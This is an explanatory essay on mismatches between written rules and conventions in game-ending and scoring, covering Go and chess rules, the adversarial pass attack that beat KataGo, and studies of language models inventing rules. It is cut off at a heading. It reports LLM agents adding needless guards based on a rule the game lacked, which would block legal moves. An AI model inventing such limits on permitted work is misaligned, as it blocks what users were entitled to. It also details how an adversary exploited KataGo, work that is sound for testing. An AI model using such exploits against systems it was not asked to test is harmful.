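# When task rules differ from the conventions a model learned, and how to specify endings and scores

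## How games of Go and chess end, on paper and in practice

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Suppose that on a small board of nine columns by nine rows (81 points), Black holds the four columns on the left (36 points) and White holds the five on the right (45 points), except that one black stone is stranded in the last two columns, behind a solid line of white stones. White passes, then Black passes. Both players can see that the stranded stone could never escape, so they remove it and count, and White wins by nine. A program that scores the stones exactly where they lie would leave that stone on the board. The 17 empty points around it would then touch both colours, so the program would award them to neither player. White would drop to 27, Black would gain a point for the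 stone, and the program would report a Black win, 37 to 27.

Both counts are correct. The program applied written rules, which are set down in a rulebook, prompt or program and which an evaluator can apply without judgement. The players relied on a convention, a practice that participants follow and expect of each other even though the written rules omit or even contradict it. The same mismatch can occur whenever software decides whether an AI agent has completed a task. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes a very similar game. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, passed in a position that a person might well have considered won, and lost the automatic count to an opponent trained to exploit it.

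### Go

A full-size Go board has 19 lines in each direction, which makes 361 points. Stones do not move once placed, but they can be captured. An empty point horizontally or vertically next to a stone is a liberty, and connected stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group removes the whole group from the board.

Ko is an arrangement of stones in which the two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. Go rules therefore require the player who lost the stone to do something else before recapturing. Some versions of the rules also ban any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, a rule known as superko.

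Seki is a standoff in which neither side should move, because whoever moves first loses stones. On one board shown by Wang and colleagues, Black wins by 8.5 points by passing but loses by 25.5 by playing on either of the two points that decide the standoff. So passing is a real move in Go, and sometimes the only good one. The half points come from komi, a bonus for White, who moves second. Wang and colleagues set komi at 6.5 in their matches, and adding that to White's total in the nine-by-nine example changes neither result.

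*The game of Go*, by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, defines the game in ten numbered rules. A game ends after two consecutive passes. The rules use area scoring, so each player gets one point for every stone of their own colour on the board and one for every empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to that colour. Players remove no stones before counting, so a program does not have to judge which stones would eventually be captured.

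Under *The Japanese Rules* (Nihon Ki-in, 1989), two passes only *stop* the game. It *ends* when the players agree which stones are alive, which are dead, and whose territory is whose. Each player then removes the opponent's dead stones from their own territory and adds them to the prisoners captured during play. Territory scoring counts surrounded empty points plus prisoners, and stones on the board are worth nothing. An appendix to the American Go Association's rules (1991) demonstrates that, with normal play under those rules, territory and area scoring always give the same score. The human and automatic results in the opening example differ because human players remove the dead stone, which they do before either kind of counting.

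Dead stones are easier to recognise than to define. Under the Nihon Ki-in's definition, stones are alive if the opponent cannot capture them, or if capturing them would allow their owner to play a new stone that the opponent cannot capture. All other stones are dead. Applying this definition to a real position means working out the best play for both sides without playing it out. Competent players do this at a glance for nearly every group, without noticing. *Major Defects in the Japanese Rules*, a critique of the older 1949 rules, says the trouble arose because the drafters wrote down the customs that Japanese players already followed. Where they could not define a custom, they added special rulings for particular shapes. There are far too many possible shapes for that to work, and the critique questions whether the result strictly counts as a set of rules.

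In the preamble to the 1989 rules, the Nihon Ki-in says that players must apply the rules "in a spirit of good sense and mutual trust". That instruction works for two people at a table, but a program cannot execute it.

Tromp and Taylor address dead stones in the comments to their rules. As a "practical shortcut", players may end the game after two passes by agreeing which points to empty. If they go on to four passes, the board is scored as it stands. Taylor defends the split by arguing that a computer or a game theorist needs only the core rules, while the comments cover live players' concerns, which come from convenience and impatience. This is a reasonable way to write a ruleset, but a programmer who implements only the numbered rules, as is natural, builds a scorer that omits the way most people finish a game.

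Between the two passes and the count, Japanese players usually fill in the leftover neutral points, often without taking turns. An annotator of an online edition of the Nihon Ki-in rules points out that this custom is neither the explicit confirmation that the text calls for nor an explicit end of the game. According to KataGo's rules documentation, the written Chinese rules appear to contain superko, but real tournaments often ignore it and use the simple ban on immediate recapture. OGS, an online Go server, implements superko for its "Chinese" games, so a player who learned from tournament practice may have a move rejected there.

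### Chess

The written rules of chess cover more of its endings than those of Go do. Under the current Laws of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2022), a player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no legal move saves it. If the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack, the game is a draw by stalemate. A program can test for both with a list of legal moves. The game is also a draw once neither side could checkmate by any series of legal moves. This is harder to test because it concerns every possible continuation, though the answer is obvious when almost no pieces are left.

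The remaining endings require a player to act. A player who resigns loses immediately, unless the opponent could not possibly have given checkmate, in which case the game is a draw. The players may also agree to a draw, or one of them may claim one when the same position occurs for the third time, or under the fifty-move rule, when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. If nobody claims the draw, the game continues, though a fifth occurrence of the same position ends it automatically in a draw.

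Players also follow conventions that go beyond the written rules. FIDE allows players to agree to a draw once each has made a move, unless the event's regulations forbid it, but many players would consider a draw after one or two moves unsporting. The Laws of Chess also rely on a human arbiter. In the preface, FIDE acknowledges that the Laws cannot cover every situation, assumes that arbiters have sound judgement, and warns that too detailed a rule might prevent them from reaching a fair solution. An automatic evaluator applies the Laws without an arbiter to decide the cases they don't cover.

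### How a program learns what counts as the end

For most of their history, game programs have combined two parts, which Plaat (2026) describes in *Learning to Play* as a search function and an evaluation function. The search function simulates the look-ahead that human players do in their heads, and the evaluation function scores how good a position is. In older chess programs, people wrote the evaluation function by hand. The modern approach is to have the program learn it from its own games.

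AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is the standard example, and KataGo follows the same plan. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, start with a neural network whose settings are random. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a guess at the final result, $v$. The part that proposes moves is the policy network, and it can play by itself, instantly. Usually a search checks its proposals first by following promising lines some way forward. Each step of that look-ahead is one visit, and AlphaZero used 800 of them per move in training. The search ends up with an improved set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules turn the last position into an outcome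 $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's settings $\theta$ to shrink

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the guess towards the actual result, the second pulls the proposed moves towards those the search ranked highest, and the third keeps the settings from growing large. AlphaZero trained this way on 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go.

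Everything such a program learns about winning comes from $z$. Its training includes no Go books or examples of people removing dead stones from the board. DeepMind supplied the exact rules, and the program used them to generate positions, to tell when a game was over and to score it. If the people who set up the training had scored the games differently, the program would have learned a different meaning of "winning", with no other standard to check it against.

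Three parts of that set-up need separate names because test designers tend to confuse them. The termination rule defines when the game or task is over, such as after two passes in Go or at checkmate in chess. The scorer is the program, model or person that turns the final state into a result. Truncation is when an outside limit on time, moves or cost stops a run before the task has ended.

When a game is cut off before it ends naturally, someone has to decide how to score it. Silver and colleagues cut off chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length and recorded them as draws, so a player who was winning at the limit got the same 0 as one who was close to losing. They also cut off Go games, but scored those under the Tromp-Taylor rules as if the players had finished. In tournament chess the usual limit is the clock, and FIDE awards the game to the opponent of the player who ran out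 of time, provided that opponent could still conceivably give checkmate. Reaching a limit can therefore mean a draw, a count of the board or a loss, depending on what the rule-makers chose. That choice tends to be hard to notice once it is made. The search that Wang and colleagues describe, for example, treats a game as finished whether it ended through two passes, a resignation or the turn limit.

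The model underlying a language-model agent learned about Go and chess by predicting text, including rulebooks, game records, beginners' questions, commentary and arguments about rules. It therefore learned the customs along with the rules, often from text that didn't distinguish between them. Developers usually train the model further, partly on tasks with automatic scoring, but a new test seldom uses a scorer the model has practised with. Testers run the model in a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its actions and enforces the rules.

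The harness determines which customs an agent can follow. A model playing Go might pass when a sensible person would and explain that the stone in the corner is dead. But if the harness accepts only moves and passes, and scores the board as it stands, the explanation won't affect the score. Outside games, an agent asked to repair a program may similarly describe the repair and ask whether to go ahead, as a considerate colleague would. The scorer then runs the program's tests on the unchanged code and records a failure.

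### Three situations that look alike

When an agent ends a task in a way that seems sensible but scores as a failure, it has sometimes learned different rules from the ones used to score it. KataGo's maintainers revised their near-Japanese ruleset around the start of 2021 because the earlier version treated one type of ko position differently from the real Japanese rules. They warn in the documentation that networks trained under the old version may still misjudge those positions, even in the updated software.

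An agent can also lose when the rules match its training exactly, because it has had too little practice with a position. After Wang and colleagues blocked the passing trick, they trained a second opponent that wins by luring KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of its stones be captured. This opponent won 95.7% of its games against a version of KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, which they estimate is much stronger than the best human players. A disagreement over rules cannot explain these losses, because capture is a basic rule of Go. KataGo probably loses because such rings seldom come up when it plays itself, although the high loss rate alone does not prove this.

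The written rules of Go do not settle every position, and players sometimes rely on custom instead. Some ko positions can cycle so that the whole board repeats. Under the Nihon Ki-in's rule, the game then ends without result if the players agree, but there is no provision for players who don't. The online annotations add that in Japan "without result" means playing the game again, perhaps at a faster pace, whereas British organisers treat it as a draw, following the precedent of a game at the 1996 Welsh Open. KataGo needed an exact stopping point for self-play, so its maintainers picked one, though any choice would contradict somebody's custom. Under their version of the simple ko rule, the game ends with no result when a position comes up for the third time with no pass in between.

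Each of these problems needs a different fix. If the rulesets differ, the tester can change one of them or tell the agent about the difference. If a program has the right rule but misreads the position, restating the rule won't help, and the program needs more practice or a better search. If a rule is missing, someone has to write it, and until then there is no fact about whether the agent failed. The cause isn't always obvious right away. KataGo's early pass can be mistaken for a clash of rules because a person might have passed there too, but Wang and colleagues had switched off its human-style options, and they report that it lost under rules it was "both trained and configured to use".

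A tester can look up the rules that produced the outcome $z$ for a self-play program and compare them with the scorer's, but a language model has no single ruleset to look up because its training text mixes Japanese, Chinese and American rules with the habits of people who never read any of them. When the model passes early, the tester usually cannot tell from the game alone whether it assumed another ruleset, misjudged the position or filled a gap in the rules the way a person would.

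## Compare the training rules with the scoring rules: why the Go program KataGo passed too early

A tester who can look up a program's training rules still has to read them closely. In 2022, Wang and colleagues released the first version of their work on KataGo, including games it had lost by passing too early. KataGo had trained on the same rules used to score those games, and the rules even contain a clause for removing dead stones that seems like it should have prevented the losses. Many Go players saw that KataGo was far ahead on the final boards by any count they would use themselves, and they concluded, reasonably but mostly wrongly, that the experimenters had judged it by rules it had never learned.

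### How the attack works

Wang and colleagues tested whether a program trained by self-play can keep weaknesses that self-play never uncovers. They froze a KataGo network so that it could not learn from its losses, then trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. Like any other player, the adversary could only place stones and pass during a game. Its one extra ability was to run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone who downloads KataGo can also do.

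The training followed AlphaZero's method with two changes. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it drew the move from KataGo's network instead of its own. The adversary started from random settings and would have lost nearly every game against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games, they swapped in a later network. The sixth and last was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating. All six opponents played without search, taking their moves straight from the policy network.

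The resulting adversary takes one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board, and drops weak stones into KataGo's area. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the experimenters worked, explains in *Pass attack*, a web page with sample games, that KataGo could easily capture most of these stones. But KataGo passes while they are still on the board, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary gets the points in its corner. Its stray stones keep most of KataGo's much larger area from counting, as the stranded stone did in the nine-by-nine example, so KataGo scores little beyond the stones it has placed. In the 2022 tests these games lasted 95 moves on average, compared with about 211 for a game between professionals.

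The best version of the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network without search. Wang and colleagues estimate that this network, without search, plays at about the level of a top-100 European player or a weak professional. The adversary is a poor player. One of the paper's authors, a Go novice, beat it overwhelmingly as both Black and White. The adversary was at some disadvantage in those games because its look-ahead predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, but its strategy depends on the opponent passing early, and he knew not to.

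Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100, a graphics processor for data centres. KataGo's training took at least 15,881 such days, so the attack needed about 0.13% as much computing to find a weakness that had remained after some 57 million games of self-play.

KataGo almost certainly loses these games because it passes. In a sample of 250 games, it lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. When Wang and colleagues barred it from passing early, it beat the same adversary every time.

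After the last move before KataGo's pass, its network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5% in every one of those 250 games, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. On average, the network predicted that KataGo would win by 134.5 points, when the adversary was one pass away from winning by 86. The adversary's own network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%, so a neural network can learn to evaluate these positions correctly under these rules.

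### Why a little search stops it

The attack works only when KataGo does very little search. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, partly because the adversary's look-ahead still modelled KataGo as playing without search. Wang and colleagues then had the adversary run KataGo's full search for each KataGo move in the look-ahead, which is slow but accurate, and the win rate at eight visits rose to 88%. It fell to 8% at 16 visits, and from 32 visits on the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo. Giving the adversary more visits made no difference.

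The reason lies in how the search scores a finished game. On each visit the search walks forward from the current position, and at KataGo's turns it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)} .$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined after move $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the policy network gives to $c$. $S$ is the number of positions examined from this point on, $S(c)$ is the number examined after $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves that the network gives a high probability and that the search has examined little. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts that term from $\bar V(c)$ and chooses the move with the lowest result.

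Most of the values that go into $\bar V$ are the network's guesses, which are badly wrong in these games. But when a line of look-ahead reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result under the rules. The first time the search tries a pass by KataGo followed by a pass from the opponent, the result is a loss. Passing then looks like the opponent's best reply, so the average value of KataGo's pass falls and the search turns to other moves. Without search, this check never happens. With eight visits it may happen too late, because the first visits go to replies the network rates as likely, but a few dozen visits are enough.

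The abstract of the paper's 2022 version, as players quoted it on a Go forum, gave a win rate above 80% against KataGo with 64 visits. The published paper puts the limit of the pass attack well below that, so anyone citing it should use the later figures.

### What the rules say about stones left on the board

Wang and colleagues scored their games under a slightly more lenient version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which they call modified Tromp-Taylor. It is KataGo's own implementation with a group of self-play settings turned on. Before counting, the scorer removes any stones inside the opponent's pass-alive territory.

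KataGo's rules documentation defines pass-alive territory in two steps. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even by making any number of moves in a row. The simplest example is a group that surrounds two separate single empty points. The rules forbid the opponent from playing on either point, because the stone would have no liberties and capture nothing, so the group always keeps both liberties. An enclosed region is pass-alive territory if every group around it is pass-alive and all but at most one of its points touch one of those groups. A program can work this out with a known algorithm, without judging how well anyone would play.

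KataGo's developers added the clause for speed. With it, the program does not have to capture stones that could never survive. A related setting ends the game automatically once every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or its territory. According to the documentation, neither changes correct play except in extremely contrived situations.

KataGo's training rules remove some dead stones, but not the adversary's, as the nine-by-nine board described earlier shows. The nine points in the board's last column touch no white stone, and the definition allows only one such point, so the stranded black stone stays and Black still wins. The definition has to be this strict because the algorithm does not assume that players are competent. A competent White would answer Black's moves, but if White never did, two columns would give Black enough room to build a group that White could not capture.

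KataGo's area in the attack games was far larger and more open than two columns. The scorer applied the clause to those boards too, and KataGo still lost, so the adversary's stones cannot have been inside pass-alive territory.

To win, KataGo needed to play on and capture more of the stones. By passing early, it risked the game without saving any points. Under area scoring, a stone counts for as much as the empty point it fills, so a player loses no points by moving inside their own area once there is nothing left to gain elsewhere.

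### Whether KataGo was playing by different rules

Go players were not impressed. In 2022, a forum discussion on the Go server OGS, titled *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, began with a worry that people would use the trick to climb the server's rankings. Players soon began to debate whether it was a trick at all. One objected that the experimenters had not really beaten KataGo, only "the server, or the ruleset or whichever it is". Similar objections appeared elsewhere, and they combine several claims that need separate answers.

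It is true that a person would have awarded these games to KataGo, and the experimenters agree. FAR AI says KataGo's prediction of a win is "in a way" right, since the stones would be easy to capture. A forum user ran one of the final boards through OGS's automatic counter under Chinese rules, and it scored the board without difficulty. The worry about rankings was mostly unfounded, because OGS doesn't offer the Tromp-Taylor rules and every ruleset it does offer has the players remove dead stones before scoring.

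Wang and colleagues had switched off `friendlyPassOk`, along with KataGo's other human-style options. This counts against a second claim, that KataGo passed early out of courtesy because its developers had built it to suit human opponents. KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, describes `friendlyPassOk` as an option for human rulesets under which players may pass before capturing every dead stone. Most of their games also used a command for matches between two copies of KataGo, and that command does not support such features.

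One of the researchers also tried to copy the adversary's play by hand. With `friendlyPassOk` off, as in the main experiments, he failed. With it on, he beat a KataGo program on the KGS server by 18.5 points under Tromp-Taylor rules, although he was a beginner and the program was ranked 8 dan. So the option does make KataGo pass early, and with it off, it took a trained adversary to cause the same mistake reliably.

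The option is easy to switch on by accident. In version 1.8.1, KataGo's developers introduced friendlier passing for any ruleset the user selects by name, except Tromp-Taylor. A user who specifies the rules one by one gets the less friendly passing unless they switch the option on. Two testers could therefore both believe they had set up Chinese rules and see different passing.

KataGo's training rules would not have scored these games as wins for KataGo. The opposite claim did the most to persuade technically minded critics, who were right that KataGo did not train on the plain Tromp-Taylor rules. But the difference is the pass-alive clause, which doesn't apply to the adversary's stones in these games. None of the other area-scoring options in KataGo's documentation would have made the games wins either. They change how the program counts certain surrounded points, or give half a point to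 the first player who passes, but KataGo still wouldn't get the points around the adversary's stones.

KataGo's network was supposed to predict the result under the rules given to it, and by that standard its predictions were as wrong as they could be. They partly fit how people judge the board, since a player who mentally removed the adversary's stones would also see a huge lead for KataGo. The network may therefore have come to evaluate the board as people do, whatever the rules said, and this could make it a better program for people to play against. However, KataGo learned through self-play, with nobody to teach it the custom. Some users may well prefer a program that passes early, but that preference is about which rules it should follow.

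Which stones provoked an early pass also depended heavily on the particular network. Wang and colleagues tried several crude opponents, including one that placed stones at random. The earlier KataGo network, from a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to this opponent when playing without search. The trained adversary, once it had adapted to the newest network, won only about 22% of games against the earlier one. Another crude opponent, which played random moves near the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White against the newest network. If every network had simply assumed that someone would remove the dead stones, their arrangement should have mattered much less.

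KataGo had the correct rule, but its network's instant judgement failed to reflect it. The best evidence is that a few dozen visits of search fixed the problem. If KataGo had been set up with the wrong rules, its search would have scored the two passes by those rules too, and looking further ahead would not have helped.

KataGo's defenders reasonably replied that nobody should expect the network to get everything right without search to check it. The sample configuration allows 500 visits per move. It cuts the search to 40% when KataGo is almost sure of winning, as it was in these games, but that still leaves 200 visits, far more than the attack can overcome. The weakness hardly matters to most people who use KataGo, but it matters a good deal to anyone who runs the network alone to save computing, or who uses the network's results to judge the whole program.

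Early passing had already caused trouble in practice. A former OGS moderator recalled in the forum discussion that, a couple of years earlier, a cheat had found a way to make a bot pass too soon and had exploited it from several accounts. When the bot's owner did not respond, the moderator shut down all the related bots. The fix was fairly easy, and the bots were back within days.

### How much practice KataGo had with these rules

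A model can be trained on a ruleset to varying degrees. KataGo's developers varied the rules between self-play games, including whether scoring was by area or territory and how the rules treated ko and capturing one's own stones. They also randomized komi around 7 points. The network received each game's settings along with the board, so a single network could learn to play differently under different rules.

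Wang and colleagues write in their appendix that modified Tromp-Taylor made up a plurality of this training data. That means only that no other combination of settings was more common, and with so many combinations, even the most common one may be rare. A footnote gives an estimate by KataGo's creator, David Wu, that the exact ruleset made up "a few %" of the data, or about 10% or even 20% if one includes versions that differ only in such things as the rules for ko and self-capture. Those differences don't affect a stray stone in a large open area, so the higher range is more relevant here.

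Wang and colleagues count 56.6 million self-play games in this network's training. If the data divides roughly as the games do, 3% would be about 1.7 million games, and 10 to 20% would be 5.7 to 11.3 million. The adversary needed only about 92,000 games to learn to win these positions and predict their outcome almost perfectly. A shortage of games under these rules therefore doesn't convincingly explain KataGo's mistake.

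A more convincing explanation is that KataGo saw too few of the right positions in training. To learn when passing loses, it needed positions where it held a large open area with enemy stones scattered through it, and where an immediate second pass would lose the game. Games between two strong copies of KataGo seldom produce such positions, because neither copy has a reason to give up most of the board and scatter hopeless stones across it. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the adversary's games look very different from those KataGo had learned from, but they did not count how often such positions came up in training. A count would be stronger evidence than the percentages in the footnote.

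KataGo may have learned the opposite habit from some of its other training games. Under its territory scoring, two passes lead to a clean-up stage in which the players can still capture dead stones. Passing with dead stones on the board is therefore harmless, and capturing them before the clean-up can lose points, because each extra move fills in some of the player's own territory. The network's input indicated which kind of scoring applied, so it could in principle have learned to pass early under one and play on under the other. It may have learned this distinction poorly for unusual boards. If so, a small part of the problem was confusion between the two kinds of scoring, even though the program's rules were set correctly, but the experiments don't separate this from simple lack of practice.

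On the evidence, KataGo had the right rules but too little experience of the positions. The people watching did not expect the scorer's verdict, and KataGo's network also failed to predict it, despite being trained to do so.

### What KataGo's developers changed

The developers later changed how KataGo's search handles passing. *Various bugfixes for search and training*, the release notes for version 1.12.4, describes two relevant changes. One affects lines of look-ahead that reach the end of a game. In those lines, the search takes more account of the difference between computer-style rules, which require players to capture dead stones before the game ends, and human-style rules, which don't.

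The other change, which the notes call a "crude hack", deals with serious misjudgments by the network that a search would normally correct. If the search tried an unlikely pass, the opponent's pass in reply could delay or prevent the correction. In the attack games, by contrast, a pass in the look-ahead had exposed the network's mistake.

According to these notes, the changes address a rare oddity discovered only a week or two before the release. The attack by Wang and colleagues had been public for longer, so the notes are not a direct answer to it. The changes also concern search, so they don't improve the network's judgement of the attacked positions when it plays without search. The second change is on by default only when KataGo analyses games or plays through the Go Text Protocol, the standard interface between Go programs and servers. Testers who run copies of KataGo against each other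 with the match command, as Wang and colleagues mostly did, have to switch it on.

A separate option in the sample configuration, `conservativePass`, stops KataGo from assuming that its own pass will end the game. It is on by default, and the file recommends it for servers whose scoring may differ from Tromp-Taylor.

### A failure that no choice of rules explains

The attack on ring-shaped groups wins by plain capture, so the oddities of Go scoring can't explain all of KataGo's losses. Search also helps KataGo much less against this attack than against the pass attack. A longer-trained version of the adversary that uses it won 72% of its games against KataGo with ten million visits per move. In five positions from games this adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

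People can use the method too. A strong Go player among the authors beat KataGo running at 100,000 visits per move. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available there at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap normally meant for a far weaker opponent.

A hand-written rule about passing stopped the other attack, but training KataGo against this one has only partly worked. Since December 2022, David Wu has started about one in a thousand of KataGo's self-play games from positions where this attack is under way. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* reports that, after months of this training, a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94% of games even without search. The experimenters then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits and seven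 out of 40 at 100,000 visits.

This limits what a tester can learn from adding search. If a little extra search removes a mistake, as it did with the early pass, the program almost certainly had the right rule but hadn't searched enough. If the mistake persists, the program may have the wrong rules, or it may have a blind spot that the search isn't deep enough to correct. The tester can tell which only by comparing the training rules with the scoring rules.

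### Making the comparison

The comparison begins with a list of every ruleset in the training mix, each with its approximate share of the data. Beside each one the tester notes the positions where it would give a different result from the scorer. For the pass attack the list is short:

| Rules in KataGo's self-play | Share of the training data | Where they differ from the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Tromp-Taylor | "A few %" | Nowhere |
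| The same, with other rules for ko or self-capture | Brings the total to about 10–20% | Repeated positions and moves that capture one's own stones |
| Other kinds of area scoring | Part of the remaining 80–90% | Seki, certain surrounded points, and half a point for passing first |
| Territory scoring | The rest | Dead stones on the board after two passes, because play continues |

The last row, boards with dead stones in open areas, is the one to investigate because a habit learned under one ruleset could do damage there under another. A tester could have found this from the documentation without training an adversary. The next step would be to set up a few dozen such boards, varying the size of the area and the arrangement of the stones, and see whether KataGo passes. Ordinary games between strong players rarely contain these positions, so they wouldn't be a good test.

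The trial has to use the same network and the same number of visits as the real test, because both changed the outcome here. The tester should also record the software version, the passing options, and whether the rules were named or spelled out, since that choice can change the program's behaviour. If KataGo passes early on these boards, repeating the trial with 32 visits or more shows whether a little look-ahead is enough to stop it.

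A ruleset missing from the training mix is a clear warning, but finding it in a large percentage of the training games is much weaker reassurance, since KataGo probably played millions of games under rules close to the scorer's and still misjudged these boards. A tester would most like to know how often the program met the disputed positions under the scorer's rules, and how those games ended. Where the self-play records are available, as they are for much of KataGo's training, the tester can search them for such boards and count them.

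## Find out which conventions a language model brings, and state the rules that differ

A tester can read KataGo's training rules and search its self-play games, but has to work out a language model's conventions from its behaviour. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) found one such convention by accident in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. They gave four language models the rules of 35 games, written in a formal logic language, and asked them to work out positions and legal moves. The rules of one game, *farmers*, omitted two common-sense lines, so a player who bought or grew one commodity lost any others they held. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, its answer identified the missing lines. During the experiment, however, the models answered as if those lines were present, without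 mentioning the gap, so their answers were wrong under the written rules.

Most people would make the same correction, so a habit like this is easy to miss.

### Run the task in three versions

The simplest way to look for a learned convention is to run a task in three versions. The familiar version uses the customary rule. The altered version changes only that rule. The disguised version keeps the altered rule but changes the names and story so that the model won't connect it with the original. The altered and disguised versions are logically the same task, so a model that succeeds on the disguised version but fails the altered one is probably applying the customary rule. If it fails both, the new rule may simply be harder.

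A good alteration changes the right answer without making it harder to find. In one example from *Absurd World* (2026), the team with the fewest points wins a penalty shootout. The model reads a short commentary and names the winner, which takes the same small amount of counting under either rule.

Disguising familiar names can itself lower a model's accuracy. With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the exact position after five moves in 73.4% of the cases that Świechowski and colleagues set it. That fell to 64.3% with random strings in place of the names, 58.3% with numbered placeholders, and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words, probably because the dictionary words have associations of their own. A tester should therefore prefer random strings, and should also test the familiar rule with disguised names to see how much of the drop comes from the disguise alone. But in *HERO'S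 JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games where a large creature may require a small weapon, meaningful names gave no reliable advantage over nonsense syllables.

A disguise can also fail because the model recognises the original game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) disguises tic-tac-toe as a game about numbers. Players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers fit on a three-by-three grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92% of its reasoning summaries. Adding five to every number lowered that to 26%, and a story about jumping across a river lowered it to 19%. The true rates may be higher, since a model can recognise a game without naming it. Before relying on a disguise,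 a tester should at least search the model's reasoning for the name of the original game.

### Rules that the game did not have

Models also bring in rules when nobody has altered anything. Some developers let a model maintain an agent's harness by reading logs of the agent's runs and adding guards, which are small pieces of software that repair or block bad actions. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that attacked KataGo) asked five models to do this for a made-up game on a four-by-four board. Each model saw logs of twelve four-move games, with every move tagged as legal. It could switch on any of four guards or none, and the correct choice was none.

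One guard, described as blocking "a special-rule violation", checked for illegal castling, a chess move that the program generating these games could not produce. In the 60 runs where the logs had no noticeable pattern, the models never switched this guard on. They chose no guards in 54 of those runs, and in the other six they chose only one guard, which had no effect.

The researchers then used logs in which the agent happened to play the same square more than once in three to five of the twelve games. The game allowed this, and the tags still marked every move as legal. In 15 of 60 runs, the models switched on the special-rule guard. One model wrote that the repeats broke "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice", a rule found in many other board games.

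| Pattern in the logs | Instruction | Note that the rules are complete | Runs with the special-rule guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Assumes failures | No | 0 of 60 |
| Repeated square, by chance | Assumes failures | No | 15 of 60 |
| Repeated square, by chance | Assumes failures | Yes | 0 of 60 |
| Repeated square, by chance | Neutral | No | 0 of 60 |
| Repeated square, by chance | Neutral | Yes | 0 of 60 |
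| Repeated square, planted | Assumes failures | No | 13 of 60 |
| Same column, a diagonal or the corners, planted | Assumes failures | No | 0 of 180 |

The invented rule appeared only when three conditions were all met. First, the pattern had to resemble a real board-game rule, since equally regular patterns that resembled no real rule had no effect. Second, the instruction had to imply that something was wrong. The original instruction told the models that they were looking at "failing games" and should remove the failures, while the neutral version called them "logged games" and asked for whatever guards the logs warranted. Third, the prompt had to leave open whether the game had other rules.

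The three-sentence note that closed this last gap is worth copying. It tells the model that the tags are authoritative and complete, that a legal move "violates no rule of this game, stated or unstated", and that there are no hidden rules. Because the note gives assurances about both the tags and the rules, the experiment can't show which of the two was responsible. The model most prone to inventing the rule, glm-5.1, still mentioned the repeated squares in some runs after reading the note, but described them as wasteful play.

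Most of the invented rules came from one model, so the overall rate of one run in four doesn't apply to language models in general. Glm-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, in 12 runs. Qwen3.7-max had three, deepseek-v4-pro had one, and the other two models had none. Three more models, tested later, invented rules in two of 36 runs. Zero in 60 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

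The set-up also pushed the models towards the mistake. A person who was told that the games were failing and offered a guard against "special-rule" violations might also have guessed at a hidden rule. But the models correctly switched the guard on in all 60 runs where the logs contained an actually illegal move, and they still did so after the researchers removed the word "special" and the other verbal hints. The invented rule did no damage here only because the guard checked for castling. A guard that blocked repeated squares would have stopped legal moves.

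Fixing the instruction is not always enough. Wang, Chen and colleagues also ran a four-round loop in which the models could add guards but never remove them. The instruction was neutral, and each round's report showed no failures in any of the twelve games. The models still added the needless guard in 11 of 60 runs. Five of these were by Deepseek-v4-flash, which had never chosen it in the single-round tests. Requiring the models to cite a game whose failure the guard would have prevented, and checking the citation with a program, did keep the needless guard out. Under that requirement, in a test with real failures, the models added both useful guards in all 60 runs and the needless one in none.

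The same researchers nearly drew a false conclusion from a security version of the experiment, in which models added defences in 59 of 60 runs where none seemed necessary. Some of the supposedly harmless text turned out to contain real attacks. After further controls, models added defences in 12 of 60 runs when harmless text used security-related words and in 9 of 60 when it used bland words, which is no clear difference. Anyone testing for conventions needs to check that the behaviour they count as a mistake is actually a mistake.

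### Rules that the models read but did not follow

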